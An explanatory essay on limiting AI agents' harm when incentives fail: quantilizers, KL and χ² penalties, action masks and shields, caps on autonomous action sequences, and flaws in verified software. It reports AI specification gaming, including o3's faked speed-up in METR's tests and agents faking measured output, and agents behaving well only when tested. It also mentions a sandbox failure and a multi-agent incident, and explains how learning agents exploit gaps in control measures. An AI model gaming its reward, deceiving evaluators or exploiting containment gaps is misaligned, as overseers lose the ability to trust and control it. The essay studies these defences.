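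In that comparison, the principal knew exactly what the agent believed and how the environment worked. Yılmaz and colleagues also propose a way for her to learn the agent's beliefs from its choices, starting from a finite list of possible beliefs. Carroll's principal has no such list and, unlike theirs, doesn't know all the actions available to the agent.

### Output that the principal can't measure

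The theorem assumes both parties can observe output. If the principal pays for measured output, her guarantee applies to measured output too. Suppose the agent finds an effortless way to make the records show 100 when it has produced nothing. With a 40% share it earns 40, more than the 24 it would get from doing the job. According to the records, the principal has made 60, well above her guarantee, but she has actually lost 40.

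This is specification gaming, like o3's fake speed-up in METR's tests. Changing the agent's share won't prevent it, because faking an output of 100 earns the agent 100*a*, while really producing it earns 100*a* − 16. The principal would need a measurement that the agent can't fake, or a way to make faking cost the agent more than doing the job.

### What pay means for a trained model

Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand that pays a company for an AI agent to write its marketing content. AI companies usually charge per token or by subscription, but a contract based on profit or audience engagement would give the company a stake in the results. Carroll's model fits this case quite well, because the company wants money, bears the running costs and has options the customer may not know about, such as using a cheaper AI model. But the contract gives the incentive to the company,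 and affects the AI model's behaviour only through the company's decisions.

For the model itself, the closest thing to pay is the reward it receives in training. A share of output would be a reward proportional to the value of its work, and cost would be anything else that training discourages, such as very long answers.

A developer has an advantage over Carroll's principal, who has to balance incentives against expense because everything she pays the agent reduces her own payoff. The developer can give a reward of any size without giving anything up, and the reward can be negative. Carroll notes that if the agent could owe money, the principal would sell him the output for a fixed fee. In the example, he would pay her 84 and keep whatever he produced, so she would get 84 whatever other actions he had available.

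In training, the equivalent is a reward equal to the full value of each outcome, including losses. The known job would then score 100 − 16 = 84 and the gamble would score 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, so a model that maximised this reward would never take the gamble.

However, the developer would have to measure the value of every outcome correctly, including outcomes of actions nobody has thought of. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on proxies shows why a reward only approximately proportional to the true value doesn't give the same protection.

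The proof also relies on the agent choosing well among its actions, which is doubtful for a trained model. Extra actions can't hurt a perfect maximiser, but they can make a learning agent worse off, for instance by making a good strategy harder to find. The model may then earn less than the known job would have paid, in which case the principal's guarantee no longer holds.

After training, a model with fixed parameters usually receives no reward. It acts on the habits it has learned, so changing the share would affect its behaviour only if training had taught it to respond to promises of payment. UK AISI lists a related question as open: which of an AI system's actions can a contract cover?

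## Limiting the harm an unlisted action can do

Giving Carroll's agent a share of output, however large, does not deter it from a gamble that rarely goes wrong, even if the loss would ruin the principal. A designer who can't fix the agent's incentives can still restrict its behaviour, either by keeping it close to behaviour that people already know they can tolerate or by enforcing the list of actions with software that blocks everything else. Both methods can work without anyone foreseeing the harmful action. However, the designer has to know how much harm the familiar behaviour does to rely on the first method, and what the software actually lets through to rely on the second.

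### Choosing at random among the better actions

A maximizer takes the action with the highest score, however strange it is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a milder rule by Jessica Taylor. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people take in a job, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the best 1% when *q* = 0.01.

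Let γ(a) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. The safety proof takes two lines:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every } a,$$

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The first line holds because the quantilizer drops most actions and makes the remaining ones 1/*q* times as likely as before. Multiplying that line by each action's harm and summing over the actions gives the second line. If the base actions do 0.001 units of harm on average, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 units on average. If a disaster has a harm of 1 and anything else has a harm of 0, the chance of disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to at most 1 in 10.

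The proof doesn't depend on which actions are harmful, so it covers actions the designer never thought of. Suppose the thieves in the base distribution climb through the window on one night in 100,000. Even if the window is the best option, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 uses it at most once in 1,000 nights, while a maximizer that knew about it would use it every night.

The chance of disaster is at worst one in ten, which happens when all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1% and so make up a tenth of that group. If they scored about the same as other actions, the chance would stay at one in 1,000. Specification gaming pushes it towards the worst case, because a flaw in the score can put a harmful action near the top.

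*When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, explains why quantilizing achieves the highest score among rules that keep expected harm within a given multiple of the base distribution's. A rule that gives a probability of ½ to an action the base distribution includes once in a million times multiplies the expected harm by 500,000 if all the harm lies in that action. Adding a bonus for common actions to the score doesn't solve this, because an agent that maximizes the combined score still tends to settle on a single action.

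A quantilizer, the agent that follows Taylor's rule, is also unlikely to build a maximizer to do its job if people in the base distribution almost never do so. This addresses an old objection to agents that aim only for "good enough", which is that they might build one.

### What the bound needs from the base distribution

A quantilizer limits harm only if its base distribution contains little of it. Suppose 2% of sales pitches contain lies, and those pitches sell best. The best 1% of pitches then all contain lies, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 always lies. With *q* = 0.1, it lies a fifth of the time. A base distribution learned from internet text would have the same problem, since that text includes plenty of cheating and flattery.

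The designer also needs to know how often the base behaviour causes harm, which is difficult for rare disasters. If none occurs in 3,000 independent trials, the designer can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then cause a disaster up to 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about three million trials without a disaster.

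Harm has to be counted separately from hidden benefits. Suppose the best-scoring 1% of actions each do 100 units of unnoticed harm, and the other 99% each do one unit of unnoticed good. The average effect under the base distribution is −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, and dividing by *q* = 0.01 suggests a loss of at most 1. But the quantilizer picks only from the best-scoring 1%, so it does 100 units of harm. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base behaviour keeps a guarantee.

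The post argues that relying on the base behaviour is still reasonable in some tasks, because people may forget to include a kind of failure in a score but shouldn't often commit that failure themselves. Quantilizing then suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, but not tasks that require something people almost never do, because the limit on rare harms also applies to rare benefits. If one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts.

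A simple approximation to a quantilizer draws *N* actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score. This makes each action at most *N* times as likely as a single draw would. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates the most that choosing among *N* answers could gain, even with a perfect judge, if their true quality follows a bell curve. This maximum is about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations for large *N*, so it grows very slowly. The table compares it with the worst case when one answer in 1,000 is disastrous and disastrous answers always score highest.

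| Answers drawn | Largest average gain, in standard deviations | Worst-case chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |

Going from 10 answers to 1,000 roughly doubles the possible gain but makes the worst case more than 60 times as likely.

### Many choices in a row

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose some harm takes ten steps, and people take each step 10% of the time when they have the chance, so they complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses afresh at every step may take all ten steps with certainty, if those steps score highest. Each choice stays within the quantilizer's limit of a tenfold increase in probability, but together the ten increases make the harm ten billion times as likely.

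The designer could have the quantilizer make a single choice among complete plans. With *q* = 0.1, the harmful plan then has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being chosen. But the agent benefits from selection only once instead of ten times, and someone has to supply a realistic distribution of complete plans.

The problem is milder when harms from separate choices simply add up. In the example with at most 0.1 units of harm per choice, 1,000 choices could cause up to 100 units, compared with 1 unit for the base behaviour. Even 100 units may be too much. The reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

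### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a related method. They train a model to score well but penalize it for moving away from the version they started with, usually in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' output distributions.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proves what such closeness can guarantee when the score is imperfect. The theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy normally produces. The correlation may break down anywhere else. If G is the gain in true reward over the base policy and Ĝ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, then

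$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy produces that pair divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations, a χ² of 4 means the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. With a χ² of 25, the bound is (2 − 3)/0.8 = −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

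A quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/*q* times as likely, so its χ² is 1/*q* − 1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve and *r* is 0.8, picking from the best half guarantees a true gain of about 0.25 standard deviations, but picking from the best tenth does not guarantee any gain. The bound therefore guarantees a gain only when selection is gentle, although stronger selection may well work in practice.

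The theorem covers an unlisted action only if the base policy sometimes takes it. If the base policy never does and the new one does, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

#### Why small changes in action aren't enough

The penalty in current use compares the two models' choices in each situation, but not how often they reach each situation. Small differences in choices can accumulate. After 10,000 steps, a walker who steps left or right with equal probability is usually within 200 steps of the start, while one who steps right 55% of the time is about 1,000 steps to the right. In one of the paper's simulations, a program's proxy counted the price of insulin, so the program gave diabetic patients slightly less at each step. This left their glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no measure of closeness in actions alone can guarantee an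 improvement in true reward.

KL divergence also penalizes rare extremes only lightly. If a new policy takes an action 1% of the time that the base policy takes once in a million times, this adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence but about 100 to χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five settings, training each program on a flawed proxy reward and then measuring the true reward. Three are medical and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth is a chatbot, with a larger and more robust reward model used in place of the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

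| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | χ² limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
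| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same limit | – |

Without a limit, every program did worse than the base policy. Limiting actions alone didn't help in the pandemic or glucose simulations. The stricter limit improved on the base policy in every setting where it differed. It achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, apparently because a good pandemic policy was too unlike the base policy for the method to reach. Marklund and colleagues list how to reduce risk without giving up capability as an open problem.

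The figures also overstate the method's performance somewhat, because they come from the best of several penalty strengths. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble knowing which strength was best. The program has to estimate χ² with another neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

### When the reference policy is itself learned

Designers usually have a model trained to imitate the trusted person, not the person's exact probabilities. Such a model leaves uncertainty about what the person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an optimizer can exploit this uncertainty.

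Suppose a trusted employee never uses the window, but the imitator, after watching for 1,000 nights, still gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A KL penalty for departing from the employee's behavior would rule the window out completely. Measured against the imitator instead, the penalty for using the window every night is only log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the designer multiplies penalties by 0.1, it falls to 0.69, which is less than the 1 point a night that the window adds to the thief's average.

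The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which follows a rule the paper summarizes as "Don't do anything I *might* never do". The imitator considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, one model might give each door 50%, while another gives each door 49% and the window 2%. The imitator then gives each door 49% and the window 0%, and it asks a person for help with the remaining 2% probability.

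If the pessimism is strong enough, staying close to this imitator restricts the agent at least as much as staying close to the real person would. But the agent may need to ask for help often, and there may be no useful policy close to such a cautious imitator.

Another remedy is to have people label more of the model's outputs, so that the score itself recognises the bad ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a limit on this approach for a model that can go wrong in *K* distinct ways. If people label *n* randomly drawn outputs and

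$$n \le \frac{K}{2}\log\frac{K}{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least 4 log(1/δ) of the bad kinds of output remain without a label. For 1,000 bad kinds and δ = 0.05, labelling 1,865 outputs leaves at least 12 kinds unlabelled with 95% probability. This holds even if every output drawn for labelling is a bad one, because random draws repeat some kinds and miss others. Someone who already knew all 1,000 kinds could label each of them once, but that person would have the complete list that designers usually lack.

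### Masks and shields

The guard can also lock the window. In software, the simplest lock is an *action mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the program chooses. If m<sub>x</sub> is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the rest, action *x* gets the probability

$$p'_x = \frac{m_x\,p_x}{\sum_y m_y\,p_y}.$$

Suppose a thief tries each of two doors 49.5% of the time and a window 1% of the time. Under a mask that forbids the window, the thief would try each door half the time. Because the thief would never climb through the window, training would never reinforce that action.

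A mask checks each action but not where it leads. A *shield* also uses a model of the environment, and blocks any action after which the agent might be unable to stay safe. Suppose a delivery robot is moving towards a staircase at 3 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 4.5 metres to stop. If the staircase is 5 metres away, the shield allows the robot to brake immediately but blocks it from keeping its speed for another second, because that would leave only 2 metres to stop in.

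To construct a shield, the designer computes the set *W* of situations from which some choice of actions keeps the agent safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if every situation that could follow it is also in *W*. By induction, an agent that starts in *W* stays there, whatever strategy it has learned. Unlike a penalty, a shield doesn't depend on the agent's incentives.

The proof relies on the model. If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the robot needs 9 metres to stop. A shield that assumes a dry floor could let it get within 5 metres of the stairs at full speed, after which no action can save it. The designer can allow for weaker brakes by widening the margin, but then the robot has to drive more slowly everywhere.

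Designers also have to say what "unsafe" means. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly point out that training with constraints shifts the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. That is clearly an improvement for a robot near a staircase, but for an assistant that writes emails, nobody has a model that predicts which messages will lead to harm.

A narrow interface reduces what the designer has to model. A program that can send a bank only "approve" or "refuse" has two possible messages per application. Letting it add 20 words of explanation raises that to a vast number. The bargaining experiments with invented treaties suggest that such added text can matter a lot.

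### Imposing a two-action game on a language model

Researchers who have language models play small games must solve a version of this problem, because a model choosing between two moves can produce thousands of different tokens. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model to play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They limited it to one token per turn, with "C" for cooperating and "D" for defecting.

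The researchers told the model which tokens to use but deliberately left every other token unmasked. They penalized anything else as an illegal move, and the software left that round out of both players' record of the game. The players therefore saw a history of only C's and D's, even if the model had sometimes produced something else.

A penalty makes illegal outputs rare but not impossible. If a trained model still produced one illegal output per 1,000 turns, about 2% of 20-round games would contain at least one. Illegal outputs did no harm here because they went only to a program that kept score. If they went to a computer that ran commands, one could take effect before the penalty arrived, so designers would need to check each output before the computer ran it.

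As with the pricing programs, a short list of moves still allowed complicated strategies. The researchers trained one player to influence how the other learned. The first player played several 20-round games in a row and saw a running count of past outcomes, while its opponent updated its strategy after each game. The first player learned to steer the other into patterns it could exploit, using only the moves "C" and "D".

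### Limiting sequences of actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes regulating sequences of actions directly. Existing rules often use training computation as a sign of risk, which misses agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning after training. Shields and similar methods require knowing the state of the environment, which Osogami considers impractical in the open world. Actions are easier to observe, and he argues that "the action space is well-defined at development", so designers can exclude inherently dangerous actions.

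Under Osogami's step-by-step proposal, an agent may take *T* actions in a row without supervision once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very little risk. After those *T* actions, it must stop or consult a person. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take, how long it may act alone, and what evidence supports the limit. Osogami presents this as a baseline for further research and accepts that it would slow the growth of autonomy.

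A cap on length restricts the agent, because a plan that needs 1,000 steps can't finish in 50. It also forces developers to write down the permitted actions. But single actions are well defined only in their form, not necessarily in their effect. A request to another company's server has a precise form, but its effect, like that of any command, depends on the software that receives it. Developers can therefore list every permitted action without covering all the possible effects.

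Even with fixed effects, there are too many combinations of actions to test more than a sample. A tenth action can also matter more than any of the first nine. Suppose an agent may transfer up to $1,000 at a time from an account that holds $10,000 for wages. Nine transfers leave at least $1,000 in the account, but the tenth can empty it. Osogami acknowledges that a series of acceptable actions can gradually make the next one unacceptable, but a designer can't tell where that point lies from a record of shorter, safe sequences.

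As with a quantilizer's base distribution, a few thousand safe runs can't show that a disaster is rare enough, especially when the disaster is human extinction, the risk Osogami considers. He also warns that an agent may recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. If so, even a very large number of safe runs would be weak evidence.

Counting actions is also difficult. Osogami suggests counting only those with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and not its private reasoning. But if "run this program" is a permitted action, one counted action can include a million operations. He would answer that an agent isn't ready for deployment if nobody can vouch for its individual actions. This is consistent, but it would rule out most agents that can write and run their own code, so the proposal best fits the narrowest agents.

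Several agents can also combine their actions. Roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board in the July 2026 incident, so a limit of 100 actions per agent would still have allowed about 120,000 actions in total. Osogami proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together, and having the agents report to each other if nobody coordinates them. He has no solution for agents that cooperate without intending to. A shared limit would have helped in the incident only if the designers had known that the agents were in contact.

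### Where verified systems fail

Masks, shields and action counters are themselves software, so a designer might want a proof that they work. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that let several computers work together reliably, each with a proof that a computer had checked. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

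The researchers looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. The bugs came from false assumptions in the proofs. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages. Others were in the specifications, which state what a system is supposed to do, or in the tools that checked the proofs.

The proofs therefore held, and the failures came from assumptions that were false. A proved shield would probably be vulnerable in the same way, through errors in the sensors that report the robot's speed, the model of its brakes or the code that passes its commands to the motors. The sandbox in OpenAI's July 2026 test also failed because of false assumptions.

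This makes the remaining work more manageable, because a designer knows where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But they studied only three research systems, and no agent was learning to exploit the bugs. An agent that gets more reward whenever an assumption fails will tend to trigger that failure more often than ordinary users would. Years of trouble-free use by people are therefore weak evidence that the same interface will contain a learning agent.
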